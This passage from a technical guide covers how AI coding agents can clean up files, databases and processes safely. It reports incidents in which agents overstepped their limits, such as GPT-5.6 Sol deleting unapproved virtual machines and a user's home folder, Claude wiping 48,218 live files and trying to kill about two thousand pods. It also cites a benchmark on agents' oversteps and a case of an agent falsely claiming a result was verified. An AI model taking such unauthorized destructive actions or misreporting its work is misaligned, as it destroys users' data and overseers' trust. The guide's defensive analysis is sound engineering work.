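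When several processes pass work to one another, checking them one at a time can wrongly suggest that the work is finished. Suppose the harness finds the worker idle, then checks the web server. Just before the second check, the server sends the worker one last order and becomes idle. The harness has found both processes idle, but the worker is now busy. Computer scientists call this problem distributed termination detection. The work has ended only when every process is idle and no message is in transit, because a message can wake an idle process.

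In 1980, Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a way to check that work shared among several processes has finished. One process starts all the work, and every message requires an acknowledgement. When a message wakes an idle process, that process withholds its acknowledgement until it is idle again and has received acknowledgements for everything it sent. The work is finished once the starting process is idle and has received acknowledgements for all its own messages.

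The method assumes that every message arrives, that no process crashes, that all processes follow the rules, and that all work descends from the one starting process. Agents often operate where these assumptions fail. A crashed worker never sends its acknowledgement, so the harness waits forever and deletes nothing. It is more dangerous if a scheduled job or a colleague sends a new order after the algorithm has declared the work over.

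The harness can reduce this risk by blocking new work first. In the example, it stops the server from accepting orders, lets the worker empty the queue, waits for the worker to exit, and only then runs the end-state check. The developer can follow the same steps by hand. These steps don't block work that arrives by another route, such as from a colleague who connects to the database directly.

### Reference counts and leases

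The harness can check whether a resource is still in use by keeping a reference count, the number of current users. The web server and the worker each add one when they open `orders_test` and subtract one when they finish. Cleanup may delete the database when the count reaches zero. Coder applies the same principle by keeping an attached file while any conversation refers to it.

If the worker crashes before it lowers the count, the count never reaches zero and the database stays until someone notices it. If the colleague opens the copy without registering, the count can reach zero while the copy is in use. A list of names is more useful than a count, because someone who finds an old entry can ask its owner about it.

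A lease solves the problem of the crashed worker because it gives each user a claim on the resource that expires unless renewed. Suppose the worker runs on the developer's laptop, and a cleanup service on the company's database server manages a lease on `orders_test`. The worker renews the lease every 30 seconds, and the lease expires 90 seconds after the last renewal. A brief network fault that blocks one renewal does no harm. If the worker crashes, the service can remove the database once the lease expires, without anyone having to report the crash.

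But a process can fail to renew its lease and still be alive. Here the laptop goes to sleep while the worker is processing an order:

| Seconds since last renewal | Worker | Cleanup service |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | Renews the lease | Sets expiry to 90 seconds |
| 10 | Pauses halfway through an order | Lease is valid |
| 30 and 60 | Misses two renewals | Lease is valid |
| 90 | Still paused | Lease expires |
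| 95 | Still paused | Drops `orders_test` |
| 130 | Wakes and tries to finish the order | Database is gone |

The service followed its rule and destroyed a database that was in use. It can be worse if another session has created a new `orders_test` by the time the worker wakes, because the worker may then write its old orders into the new database. To prevent this, the service can number the leases and the database can reject any write that carries an old number, but this doesn't restore the deleted database.

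A 15-minute lease would have outlasted the worker's two minutes of sleep, but every crashed worker would also hold its database for 15 minutes, and a laptop closed over lunch would still lose its data. It is safer to treat expiry as a reason to investigate. The service can confirm that the worker has exited before dropping the database. If it can't reach the worker, it can block new connections to the database, which an administrator can undo.

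A lease can also keep being renewed after the work has stalled. Some programs send renewals from a separate part of the program, which may keep running while the main work is stuck. Cloudflare shuts down an idle agent after roughly 70 to 140 seconds, but a developer can prevent this with a heartbeat, a repeated signal that resets the timer. Cloudflare's recommended function ties the heartbeat to one piece of work and stops it when that work finishes or fails, so work that hangs without failing would presumably keep the agent running.

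### Keeping the evidence until someone has checked

Leftover files are often the best evidence of what an agent did. The false claim about the equation was discovered because the script still existed. If Sol had deleted it as a temporary helper, the reader would have had only the sentence saying the result was verified.

The same could happen with `orders_test`. The temporary folder holds the worker's logs, and the database copy holds the processed orders. If the agent deletes both and then reports that all 500 orders came out right, the developer has to run the test again to check the report. Logs are weaker evidence if the agent could have edited them (see "Keeping a record the agent cannot erase"), but even those logs are usually better than none.

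Cleanup should therefore wait until the end-state check has passed, though the agent can free some resources earlier. Once the server has accepted the last order, the harness can stop the server and release its port but keep its logs. It can also delete exported data that the developer could regenerate in a few minutes.

A longer delay before deletion makes sense if the check fails, if the run ended because the budget ran out, or if the agent's report conflicts with what the check found. Somebody will want to know what went wrong and may need the half-finished files to find out. A designer could have the harness keep everything from such runs until a person approves its deletion, and automatically delete what successful runs leave behind on a fixed date.

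The argument against waiting is strongest for sensitive data. If `orders_test` contains real customers' names and addresses, every extra day gives an intruder another chance to copy them. The developer can avoid much of this problem by filling the test database with invented customers from the start. There is then little reason to hurry, since keeping the database for three more days costs about a dollar at the $10 a month assumed earlier. If the data is real, the harness can save the check's results and a log without personal details, then drop the database.

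## Identifying the files and processes the agent created

Once the end-state check has passed and the worker has exited, the agent in the `orders_test` session can begin to delete. It has to match every item on its list with something it created. Although the agent started the server and wrote the files itself, after three hours and a compaction its context may contain little more than a name for each item. Most deletion commands need only a name, so the agent could run them without confirming the match.

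### Names, paths and patterns

Names usually describe what something is for but not who made it. Suppose a colleague created a database called `orders_test` last month. The agent tries to create a database with the same name and fails because the name is taken, but the next command in its script still loads the test orders into the colleague's database. `orders_test` now appears dozens of times in the agent's history, and a single error message is the only sign that the database belongs to someone else.

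One name can also refer to different things on different machines. If a settings file switches the connection from the test server to the main server, `DROP DATABASE orders_test` deletes any database with that name on the main server. In the shared temporary directory, a pattern such as `/tmp/orders*` matches both the agent's own exports and a report that another program saved as `/tmp/orders_march`.

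Because the agent works under the developer's account, the operating system lists the developer as the owner of both the agent's exports and the family photographs, so file ownership can't distinguish them. Creation dates can mislead too. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, an investigation of user complaints, found reports of the model deleting and re-creating a file when it failed to apply an edit. OpenAI was concerned that an interruption between the two steps could leave the user without the file. Even when both steps succeed, the user's file has a new creation date, so a search for leftovers created since the session began would include it.

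In the case of the three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), GPT-5.6 Sol had exact names from the user, an OpenAI employee, and still cleaned up the wrong ones. OpenAI summarises the case roughly as follows:

1. The user authorised the deletion of machines 1, 2 and 3.
2. The model looked for them in one namespace, a named section of a larger system, and did not find them.
3. It chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking.
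4. It killed active processes and force-removed worktrees, which are extra working copies of a Git repository.
5. The user objected, and the model stopped. It acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be gone.

The harness should have compared the approved names with the actual targets before the first destructive command. The user had approved machines 1, 2 and 3, so a command aimed at machine 5 should have failed. When a named machine is missing, someone may have deleted it already or it may be in another namespace, and neither is a reason to delete a different machine.

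The agent also proceeded despite two warnings. Active processes suggest that somebody is using a machine, and Git normally refuses to remove a worktree that contains uncommitted changes unless the force option is used. A designer could require approval for any command with a force option, since developers often add such options because the ordinary command has failed.

### How often agents guess the target

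In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents make this kind of mistake. They wrote 69 tasks from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. Many are cleanup jobs, such as deleting stale branches, clearing a build cache or removing an old package. Each task is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour.

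Ji and colleagues produced 32 versions of each task's instruction, 2,208 in total, and kept the files, tools and correct action the same. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels) and whether the action affects a contained system or a shared production system (two levels). The most precise versions give the target's full, unique name, while vaguer ones use phrases such as "the old one", which fit several candidates.

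Each test ran in an isolated container with permission prompts switched off. A script restored the starting state before each run, and a program then compared the system's state before and after the run. A run is a safe success if the agent performed the intended action on the intended target and did nothing more. The agent hit a wrong target if it acted on any other object. It went over scope if it did more than the task required, for example by using a broader or more destructive command. Ji and colleagues count a run with either or both of these faults as an overstep.

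They tested three harnesses, Claude Code, Codex and the open-source OpenCode, with three models:

| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstep | Overstep, as a share of runs in which the agent acted | Agent asked a question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
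| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

In every combination, the agent overstepped more often than it succeeded safely. Violations occurred in 27.0–46.3% of all runs. The abstract reports 55.8–67.8% of runs, but that range counts only those in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and also the most oversteps, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked. A company that compared these agents only by completed tasks would pick DeepSeek-v4.

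Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that hit a wrong target rose from 9.6% when the instruction named the target in full to 75.1% when the description was vaguest. Unclear wording about the action had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 31.9% to 50.4%. Even when the target was fully named, the agents went over scope in 31.4% of runs.

The agents acted about as often on shared production systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained systems (65.5%). Designers therefore can't rely on an agent to become more careful as the possible damage grows, and have to build safeguards into the harness.

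Over-scope actions were most common in tasks that involved shared resources. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% for infrastructure tasks, compared with 14.4–37.6% for other kinds of task. The 77.2% figure is rough because the paper lists seven infrastructure tasks in one place and counts three in another.

These rates don't predict how often an agent will make mistakes in an ordinary office, because Ji and colleagues deliberately made most of the instructions vague and their containers lacked clues that a real workplace offers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are also small models, much less capable than the best now available. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship when it substituted the three virtual machines.

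The results also suggest an easy improvement, which is to give the agent an explicit tool for asking the user questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on whether the harness includes such a tool.

### Ownership records, labels and task accounts

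An ownership record is a list, kept outside the model, of what the agent created during a task. The harness adds an entry whenever it carries out a command that creates something, and later allows a deletion only if the target matches an entry. For the `orders_test` session, the record might look like this:

| Item | What the harness records | What it checks before deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary folder | Full path and the file system's ID for the folder | The ID is the same and the path leads to the same place |
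| Server and worker | Process number and start time | Both match |
| Database copy | Server address and the database's internal ID | Both match on the current connection |
| Three notes | Path and a fingerprint of the contents | Nobody has edited the note since |

The harness should write an entry before it runs the creation command and fill in the ID afterwards. If the harness crashes in between, an administrator can see from the incomplete entry what to look for. If it wrote entries only after running the command, the same crash would leave a database with no entry. If the command fails because a colleague already has a database named `orders_test`, the harness marks the entry as failed and later refuses to drop that database.

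Because the record is outside the model's context, compaction can't shorten it. If only the harness can write to the record, the agent also can't add an entry for something it wants to delete but didn't create.

A harness records commands, but a single command can create things that its text doesn't mention. For example, a test script may create 40 databases in a loop. The harness can list the databases before and after the script runs, but the second list will also include any that colleagues created in the meantime. It is safer to treat anything missing from the record as someone else's. Some of the agent's leftovers will then remain, and the shop will pay a few dollars for storage until someone deletes them.

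A record that the agent created something also doesn't prove that it still belongs only to the agent. A colleague may have added a week of their own work to `orders_test`. For small items such as notes, the harness can detect this by comparing the contents with the fingerprint. For a database, it could check who else has connected or written to it since the task began.

Cloud providers let users attach labels to machines and storage, such as `task=orders-17` or `created-by=agent`. A colleague who finds a labelled machine can see where it came from without needing access to a private record. But anyone with permission to edit the machine can usually change its labels, and a colleague who copies the machine may copy the label too. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many computers, an empty label selector matches every object, so a cleanup program that builds its filter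 from a missing value may select everything. Requiring both the label and the ownership record to match protects against most of these errors.

A separate account for each task gives stronger protection, because the operating system or database enforces it. If the shop creates a login for this task alone in the database program PostgreSQL, that login can drop the copy it owns but not the real orders database. This holds even if the agent confuses the two names and the harness has a bug.

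Task accounts take work to set up. On Linux, the right to delete a file normally depends on the permissions of its folder, so a task account that can write to the shared project folder can delete the developer's files there, even though it doesn't own them. The shared temporary directory usually has an extra setting that prevents this. The arrangement also fails if the agent can find the developer's password in a settings file and use it.

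### When a deletion reaches outside the folder

For files, the simplest arrangement is a dedicated folder for each task. The agent works only inside it, and the harness deletes the whole folder at the end, so nobody has to decide file by file what to delete. But this works only if the agent stays inside its folder and the harness deletes the right one.

In July 2026, developers complained that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that one lost nearly everything on his Mac. Willison (2026) quotes an explanation given on 16 July by Thibault Sottiaux, the Codex team's leader. The model had tried to define a temporary directory by changing HOME, a setting that holds the path of the user's personal folder. It then deleted the real home folder, which Sottiaux called an "honest mistake".

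Changing HOME can be sensible, because it keeps a program under test away from the user's real settings. The mistake can happen in several ways, and this is a plausible one:

1. The agent sets HOME to `/tmp/test1` and runs a test.
2. The harness opens a new shell (the program that executes typed commands) for the agent's next command. In the new shell, HOME has its usual value, `/home/maria`.
3. The agent runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` to remove the temporary folder.
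4. The shell replaces `$HOME` with `/home/maria` and deletes Maria's files.

The command in step 3 looks the same in either shell, so a person who approves it from the text alone cannot see the difference. The harness should have resolved the actual path and checked it against the folder the agent had created.

Sottiaux said the deletions happened most often when users gave Codex full access without a sandbox or automated review. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a safer default, which lets Codex on a developer's machine write only to the active workspace. That limit would have blocked the deletion of a home folder outside the workspace. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI described such cases as extremely rare but said they shouldn't happen even in unprotected mode.

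Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) reports that in July Sottiaux promised new instructions for the model, more guidance towards safer permission modes, and extra safeguards in the harness. Second-hand reports describe the changes that followed. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a consultancy's news item of 20 August relaying The Decoder, says Codex now verifies the target of any deletion command before running it. OpenAI also closed a route by which users could switch on full access unintentionally, so some users may have had full access without choosing it. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME, strengthened the automated checks on high-risk deletions, and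 gave the model further safety training.

Of these changes, verifying the target seems the most useful, because it doesn't depend on which variable the agent misuses. But a check that only inspects shell commands would miss a Python script that deletes the same folder.

Using a new variable instead of HOME can also be dangerous. If the agent stores its path in `TEST_DIR` and that variable is empty in the next shell, `rm -rf "$TEST_DIR"` deletes nothing, but `rm -rf "$TEST_DIR"/*` becomes `rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete everything on the computer. Writing out the full path from the ownership record avoids both problems.

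Developer Sebastien Guillemot lost his home folder while trying to set up dedicated folders for agents' temporary files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, he was tired of agents leaving junk in the temporary directory and asked Claude to write a script that gave each agent its own folder there and emptied it afterwards. Claude then tested whether the script would refuse dangerous targets, including the home folder. The script refused them, but the test's cleanup step used the same variable name as the test, so it deleted the home folder. Guillemot recovered most of the 700 GB from Git, session logs and other sources.

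Tom's Hardware suggests that Anthropic's automatic switch to an older model during the work contributed, which is possible but hard to establish from one case. The more obvious fault is that the test used a real home folder. The same bug would have done no harm in a container with a made-up home folder.

A deletion that starts in the right folder can also reach files outside it. On Windows, a junction looks like an ordinary folder but points to another location on the computer. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts a Reddit post, which has since disappeared, by a developer who had asked Claude Code for 11 repairs to a project and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. The last required rebuilding a "mirror", a test copy of the project that contained 614 junctions pointing to the live files.

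The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. That script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. About 7,300 belonged to the old mirror, and the other 48,218 were live files that the script reached through junctions. It deleted more than 500 files a second, so a developer who noticed the problem after ten seconds would already have lost thousands. The deletion also destroyed the stored history in the project's Git folder, so Git could still list file names but could not restore their contents.

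TechRadar's two articles differ on what went wrong inside the script. One reports that the agent did not recognise junctions as pointers. The other, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, reports that the script protected junctions at the top level but not what lay in the folders below. Both rely on the developer's account. *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, by yurukusa, lists an earlier user report of the same kind of accident, in which Claude Code followed a junction and wiped a folder of user profiles.

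On either account, the script should have checked for links at every level and removed any link without touching its target. Standard Unix deletion commands generally do this already, but an agent that writes its own deletion script loses that protection. Counting the files in a trial run would also have helped. The old mirror held about 7,300 files, so a list of 55,550 would have given the agent a clear reason to stop.

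### Stopping a process safely

Programs need a chance to finish their work before they stop. On Linux and macOS, the harness can request a shutdown by sending the process a SIGTERM signal. A well-written worker then accepts no new tasks, completes the current one, saves its data and exits. SIGKILL ends the process immediately, and the program can't intercept it or save anything first.

The harness usually checks the process against the ownership record, sends SIGTERM and waits for a grace period. If the process is still running after that, the harness sends SIGKILL and logs doing so. It then confirms that the process has exited and the port is free.

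After sending SIGTERM, Docker waits 10 seconds by default before sending SIGKILL, and Kubernetes waits 30. Ten seconds is enough for a worker that handles one order every two seconds. But if the worker also writes a summary that takes 40 seconds, SIGKILL will stop it partway and leave a broken file. A worker killed between charging a customer and marking the order as paid may charge the customer again after a restart. Designers can set the grace period to the length of the program's longest single step, plus some margin. A longer wait does little harm unless something else needs the port.

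Stopping one process may not stop the work, because a process can start others. An agent that launches a web server through a helper program may have only the helper's process ID. If it kills the helper, the server can keep running and occupying its port. The harness can usually prevent this by starting the helper in a new process group. Programs that the helper starts normally join that group, so the harness can signal them all at once. Some programs leave the group on purpose to keep running in the background, and a signal to the group doesn't reach them.

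A process cannot escape a container as easily. When the first process in a Linux container ends, the kernel, the core of the operating system, kills all the others without first asking them to exit. When Docker stops a container, by default it sends SIGTERM, the signal that requests an exit, only to the first process. That process therefore has to pass the signal on and wait for the others to finish, or they get no time to shut down cleanly.

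Process numbers also become unreliable over time because operating systems reuse them. Suppose the worker has number 4121 and crashes, and the developer then opens a text editor that receives the same number. If the agent later runs `kill 4121`, it closes the editor. Recording the worker's start time prevents most of these errors, because the editor's start time won't match. On Linux, a harness can avoid the problem entirely by holding a pidfd, a reference that always points to the same process.

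Agents that have lost the process number often use the program's name instead. The command `pkill node` signals every program called `node` that the user is allowed to stop, including another agent's server and perhaps part of the developer's editor. Searching by port can also find the wrong process, even though only one program normally listens on a given address and port. If the developer already had a server on port 3000, the agent's own server failed to start, and killing the process on that port stops the developer's server. A common command for finding processes by port, `lsof -i :3000`, also lists programs connected to the server, so an agent that kills everything on the list also closes any browser with the page open.

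These mistakes can do more damage on shared machines. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the groups of containers in which Kubernetes runs programs. Claude had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, the processors used to train AI models. An automated reviewer stopped the commands before they ran (see "Using a second model to approve deletions").

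Anthropic doesn't give the agent's reason for the command, but no check confirmed that the agent owned each job. The harness could have compared the list of pods with the jobs this session had started, and refused the whole command if any were missing from that record. A limit on how many jobs one command can stop would be a useful second check, since an agent that has started 12 jobs doesn't need to stop two thousand.

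### Why a killed process rarely comes back

A deleted file sometimes survives on the disk for a while, and recovery software may find it. But when a process ends, the operating system takes back its memory and clears each part before giving it to another program. The system has no built-in way to restore that memory, and restarting the program starts a new process with none of the old contents.

Training jobs usually save copies of their progress, called checkpoints, at intervals. If an agent kills a job, the job loses all work since its last checkpoint, or all of its work if it never saved one. A job that uses 200 GPUs and saves every hour would lose half an hour of work on average if killed at a random moment, which is 100 GPU-hours.

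Some tools can copy a running process to disk and restart it later, but somebody has to use them before the process ends, and they don't work for every program. An agent that is unsure whose process it has found can suspend it instead of ending it. The signal SIGSTOP freezes a process with its memory intact, and SIGCONT resumes it. Suspending the process frees the processor, though not the memory or the port, and gives the developer time to answer. It can still cause problems, since other programs may time out waiting for a frozen server, and a frozen worker can't renew its lease.

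### Disposable environments

A designer can avoid most of these questions by giving each task its own container or virtual machine and destroying the whole environment when the task ends. Everything inside either came with the standard image or appeared during the task, so the harness only has to record the environment's ID in its ownership record. If the agent deletes its home folder by mistake, the harness can start a new environment from the same image.

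OpenAI's cloud version of Codex runs each task in a container that OpenAI manages, with no access to the user's computer. During setup, the container can use the network and any passwords the user has supplied, for example to install software. Codex removes the passwords before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user allows internet access.

The protection ends where the environment connects to something outside it. Developers often share a project folder between their computer and a container so that the agent can work on the real files. If the agent runs `rm -rf` on that folder inside the container, it deletes the developer's originals. Destroying the container doesn't delete the shared folder or any junk the agent put there. Docker's storage volumes are also easy to delete by mistake, because `docker compose down` removes a project's containers but keeps its named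 volumes, while `docker compose down -v` also deletes those volumes and any database stored in them.

Credentials can give an agent access to systems outside its own folders. If the agent in the `orders_test` session works in a container but holds the developer's database login, it creates its copy on the company's server, where it can also delete the real orders. Destroying the container doesn't remove the copy or cancel the login. It may also destroy the only record of the copy's name, so the ownership record belongs outside the container. The harness can issue a login that works only for this task and expires when the task ends, but someone still has to delete the copy.

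Results are lost if the harness destroys the environment before copying them out. For example, the agent may have fixed the bug but saved the fix only inside the container. A safe order is to copy the code, test results and logs to permanent storage, confirm that the copies are complete, and only then destroy the environment. For code, the harness can check that the final commit exists on the shared server. If the harness keeps the environment of a failed run as evidence, it could save a snapshot (a stored copy of the environment's state) so that the shop can stop paying for the machine (see "Making deletions reversible").

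The harness also has to destroy the right environment, since destroying the wrong one does more damage than deleting one wrong file. The virtual machines that GPT-5.6 Sol cleaned up may have been somebody's temporary workspaces, and at least one seems to have held work that existed nowhere else. A designer can reduce this danger by letting the harness destroy only the environment whose ID it received at creation, and by giving the agent no command for destroying environments.

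Disposable environments take time to build and start, and they can't be used when the task is to change a live system. But the shop could use one to test a change to the orders database, by running the web server, the worker and a small database of invented orders in one container. The agent would then have no reason to connect to the company's database server.

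## Making deletions reversible

An ownership record can show that the agent created the `orders_test` database, but the developer may still want it back next week. If the harness kept a copy, restoring the database takes a few minutes. The care a deletion needs therefore depends largely on whether somebody can undo it.

### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes by their effect on the world outside the model:

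- A read-only action, such as reading a file, changes nothing and needs no undo.
- A reversible action has an exact inverse. For example, an agent that has switched a setting on can switch it off again.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can lead to an acceptable result. A traveller can cancel a booked ticket for a fee, and someone who emailed a wrong price can send a correction.
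- An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one at prohibitive cost. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

Zhai and colleagues call read-only actions "idempotent" and give a formula that requires doing the action twice to have the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file also satisfies this formula, because deleting it again changes nothing. To identify read-only actions, a designer should instead use the condition in the paper's text, that the action leaves the world unchanged.

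The deletions in the `orders_test` session fall into different classes, and some can move from one class to another:

| Proposed deletion | Class at the end of the session | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the server and the worker | Compensable: new processes do the same job but lack what the old ones held in memory | A saved copy of their memory could make it reversible |
| Delete the temporary folder | Exports compensable, because the agent can export them again; logs irreversible | A copy makes both reversible |
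| Drop `orders_test` | Compensable: the agent can copy the orders database again and resend 500 test orders | Irreversible if a colleague has added work and no backup exists |
| Erase three notes | Reversible while the session's saved history still contains their text | Irreversible after the harness deletes that history |

The same command can belong to any of the last three classes. `rm report.csv` is reversible if the harness holds an identical copy, compensable if a script can produce a similar report, and irreversible if the file was the only copy. Zhai and colleagues list creating and deleting a file as inverses, but re-creating a deleted file undoes the deletion only if its contents are still available.

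The harness therefore has to check for a copy just before the deletion. Zhai and colleagues also propose scoring a whole task by the share of its available tools that are read-only or reversible. This score is of little use to the designer of a coding agent with a shell, because the shell is a single tool that can both list a folder and erase a disk.

### Quarantine folders and soft delete

A quarantine folder holds files that the agent tries to delete. Instead of running `rm`, the harness moves the file there, records its original path and permissions, and erases it after a set period. To undo the deletion, the harness moves the file back. Moving even a 12 GB file within the same disk is almost instant, because the operating system changes only the file's location in its index.

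For the same reason, quarantine frees no space until the final erasure, so it doesn't help when the disk is full. The harness can move the files to another disk instead, but then it has to copy all 12 GB and confirm the copy is complete before removing the originals. The harness also has to catch every deletion, including any that a script makes without `rm`. A sandbox can ensure this by forbidding direct deletion and making the agent ask the harness to remove files.

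Soft delete applies the same idea to databases and online services. The program marks a record as deleted and hides it, and a scheduled job erases it when the retention period ends. For a whole database, such as `orders_test`, an administrator can rename it and block logins. Any program that still needs the database then fails immediately, while the data is intact.

Soft delete marks a record as deleted instead of erasing it, so it works only if every program checks for the mark. If a shop's newsletter program doesn't, customers who closed their accounts will keep receiving emails.

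Deleted data has to be kept for longer than it takes someone to notice the mistake. Seven days may be plenty for a file that developers open every morning, but not for a table that an accountant uses once a month.

### Snapshots and process checkpoints

A file-system snapshot preserves every file on a disk or volume as it was at one moment. Many file systems create one in seconds by keeping the old data in place and writing later changes elsewhere. The snapshot takes little space at first and grows as files change.

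Unlike quarantine, a snapshot can protect files without anyone having to predict which ones the agent will delete or which program will delete them. In the junction accident, the agent's script removed 48,218 live files and the Git history that could have restored them. A snapshot taken beforehand would have preserved both if it covered the volume holding the live files.

A snapshot on the same disk as the original files is lost if the disk fails. Restoring the whole snapshot discards everything that other people have saved since, so it is usually better to copy out only the missing files. A snapshot taken while a database is writing may contain a half-finished change. Most databases can recover from this as they would from a power cut, but only if the snapshot captures all their files at the same moment.

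Preserving what a running program holds in memory requires a process checkpoint. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists two general tools for this, CRIU and DMTCP, and a newer one, DeltaBox, which rolls back the files and processes in an agent's sandbox.

A process checkpoint has to match the data the process uses. Suppose the harness saves the worker's memory after order 31, and the worker continues to order 40 before it stops. If the harness restores the worker but not the database, the worker may process orders 32 to 40 twice. Restoring the worker also doesn't restore the programs at the other end of its network connections, so it may have to reconnect.

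### Undoing several steps in reverse order

A cleanup often consists of several steps, and one may fail after others have succeeded. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a method for such jobs in which each step has a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
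|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Stop accepting test orders | Accept them again |
| 2 | Stop the worker | Start a new worker |
| 3 | Rename `orders_test` and block logins | Restore the name and the logins |
| 4 | Remove the database from the shop's monitoring list | Put it back |

If step 4 fails, the harness restores the database name, then starts a worker, then accepts orders. A worker started before the name was restored would find no database. `DROP DATABASE` cannot be undone without a backup, so it should run only after every other step has succeeded.

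Undoing file operations in the wrong order can destroy data. Suppose an agent renames `report` to `report_old` and then creates a new `report`. To undo this correctly, the harness deletes the new file and then renames `report_old` back to `report`. If it does the rename first, the original overwrites the new file, and the delete step then removes the original.

Zhai and colleagues' recovery algorithm handles users who change their minds during a task. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request and undoes everything from that point on. In tests with simulated tools for travel, events and reports, it matched the quality of restarting from scratch and wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps. As printed, however, the algorithm runs the inverse actions in the order in which the agent originally acted. A designer who adopts it for files should reverse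 that order.

Sagas have two other limits. Other people can see and act on the intermediate states, for example by creating a new `orders_test` while the old one has a different name. A compensating action can also fail, so the harness needs to record its progress and be able to retry.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that two research systems apply the method to agents. One of them, SagaLLM, has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the job, and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. A model that has misunderstood the job may write the wrong compensating actions.

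STRATUS, which repairs faults in running systems, groups an agent's actions into limited batches and takes a checkpoint for each batch. A separate undo agent keeps a list of the actions taken, and STRATUS keeps or undoes each batch based on a measure of the fault's severity. This protects against repairs that visibly make matters worse, but it would probably miss the deletion of an old backup, since nothing appears to break until someone needs the backup.

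### What it costs to keep deleted data

Storage is often cheap. At an assumed $0.02 per GB per month, keeping the session's 12 GB for 30 days costs $0.24.

Keeping worthless files for 30 days before deleting them permanently can cost more than it saves. In the earlier example, there is a 1% chance that deleting the folder is a mistake, and the mistake would cost $20, so the expected loss is $0.20. Keeping the folder for 30 days costs more than that. Keeping it for a week costs less than six cents and still lets the developer undo any mistake they notice within a few days.

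The cost also grows with use. Suppose a developer produces 12 GB in each of five sessions a day and works about 21 days a month. With 30-day retention, that developer has about 1,260 GB in storage at any time, which costs about $25 a month. A shop with a hundred such developers pays about $2,500 a month. The price of laptop storage doesn't account for the disruption when a full disk stops other programs. Keeping an idle cloud machine running in case it is needed costs even more than storage, so the harness could save a snapshot of its disk and release the machine.

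Sometimes the law doesn't allow a company to keep data at all. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it for their stated purpose, and in many cases people can demand that it be erased without undue delay. A company that moves a customer's record to a quarantine folder still holds that record. If the company encrypts each customer's data with a separate key, it can destroy the key when the customer asks for erasure, which makes every copy unreadable. Other laws require companies to keep some records, such as invoices, for years, so deleting them too early can also be unlawful.

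Leaked passwords are another case in which an undo is unwelcome. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' test tasks, an agent has to remove leaked credentials from a Git repository, including from old versions that no branch refers to. Some of these versions hold the only copies of several coworkers' unfinished work. The agent has to put that work back on a branch before it starts the cleanup, or the work will be permanently lost.

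### Rolling back the agent and rolling back the world

A harness can return an agent to an earlier point by cutting off the later part of its context. Zhai and colleagues point out that this is always possible because the context is only data. But cutting the context doesn't bring back a deleted file. If the harness removes the record of `DROP DATABASE` from the context without restoring the database, the agent will act as if the database still exists, and if an administrator restores the database without changing the context, the agent will act as if it is gone.

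Zhuang and colleagues built AgentRewind to restore an agent's files and context together. Before each model decision, the system saves the context and records changes to the files in the agent's workspace. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a short note about what went wrong. AgentRewind restores both the files and the context to that point, then adds the note.

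The team tested it on 82 long engineering tasks, adapted from existing benchmarks, with the model GPT-5.4. They also switched off one part at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context but not the files was worse than having no rewind, presumably because the agent was then wrong about what its folder contained. Leaving out the note also did harm. An agent with no memory of a failed attempt can easily repeat it, and the test ended a run after five consecutive failures on the same requirement.

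One case shows how an exact undo differs from compensation. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, had to preserve six deliberately broken image files, but it ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote them with valid images. Without rewinding, it made new broken files that triggered the right errors but did not match the originals, and it never completed the task. With AgentRewind, it restored the originals, kept its earlier repairs, changed the setting and met all ten requirements.

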